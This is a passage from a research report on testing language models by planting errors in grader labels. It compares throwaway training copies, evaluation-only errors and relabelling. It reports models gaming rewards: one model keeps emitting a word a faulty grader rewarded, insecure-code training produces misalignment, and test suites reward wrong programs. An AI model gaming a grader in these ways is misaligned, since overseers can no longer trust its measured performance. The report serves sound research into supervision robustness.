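| Plant errors in a throwaway copy | almost none, if the copy's outputs stay out of later training | the copy may behave differently from the released model |
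| Plant errors only in evaluation | almost none, if the transcripts stay out of later training | the test doesn't show what the model learned from errors in training |
| Plant very few errors in training | low for patternless errors, possibly high for patterned ones | a few patternless errors mostly test memorisation |
| Correct the labels afterwards | some effects may remain | the corrected model is no longer the one tested |

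To make a throwaway copy, the developer saves the model partway through training and continues with two runs, one with the planted errors and one without. After comparing the two models, the developer deletes the one that trained on the errors. This requires at least one extra training run, but it lets the developer plant patterned errors and errors on hard questions that would be too risky to use in training the released model.

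The copy may not behave like the released model. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models tolerated wrong labels in mathematics but not in graph problems, which are rarer in their original training data. Additional training on mathematical text made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. A copy that splits off before an important stage of training could therefore respond differently from the finished model, and a smaller copy is an even less reliable guide.

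Yue and Vance trained one model twice with the same grader and got different results. A developer should therefore train several copies and report how much they vary. The copies can show how this kind of model responds to a grader's errors, but not which of the grader's natural errors the released model has already learned.

Planting errors only in evaluation has the advantage of testing the released model itself. A developer could use both methods by training the copies on data with planted errors and giving the released model an evaluation with planted errors. If the copies took the same evaluation and got similar results, that would be some reason to trust them as stand-ins for the released model.

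Using very few errors gives only limited protection, since twelve wrong verdicts were enough to make models stop naming the capitals of former states. Errors with no pattern are safer, but even one wrong label can make a model memorise an answer and give it against its own reasoning, as in the answer thrashing that Anthropic observed. A developer who still wants planted errors in a released model should choose facts that nobody will rely on and test the model on related questions afterwards.

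Undoing what a model learned from planted labels is harder than correcting the labels in the dataset, because the tester has a list of those. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment from insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, but some of the other behaviours they measured had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The effect was harder to remove in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, described in *Checking the Checkers*. Using a faultless grader on every second training step prevented the model's performance from collapsing, but the model kept producing the word that the faulty grader rewarded.

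Developers can look for accidental errors at the same time. Li and colleagues' label-swap audit checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute, though they tested it on classifiers, not on language models that write free text. For programming tasks, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) predicts before training which software tests will reward wrong programs.

Changing the training method is a poor substitute for correcting the labels. When half the labels were wrong, none of the five modified methods that Zhu and Kang tried consistently improved on the standard one. Many older remedies estimate how often labellers confuse one category with another. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when the answers have no fixed categories.

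A developer who needs to be sure that no effect remains has to go back to a version saved before the model trained on the planted errors and retrain it with the right labels. The developer can then discard the model that trained on the errors.
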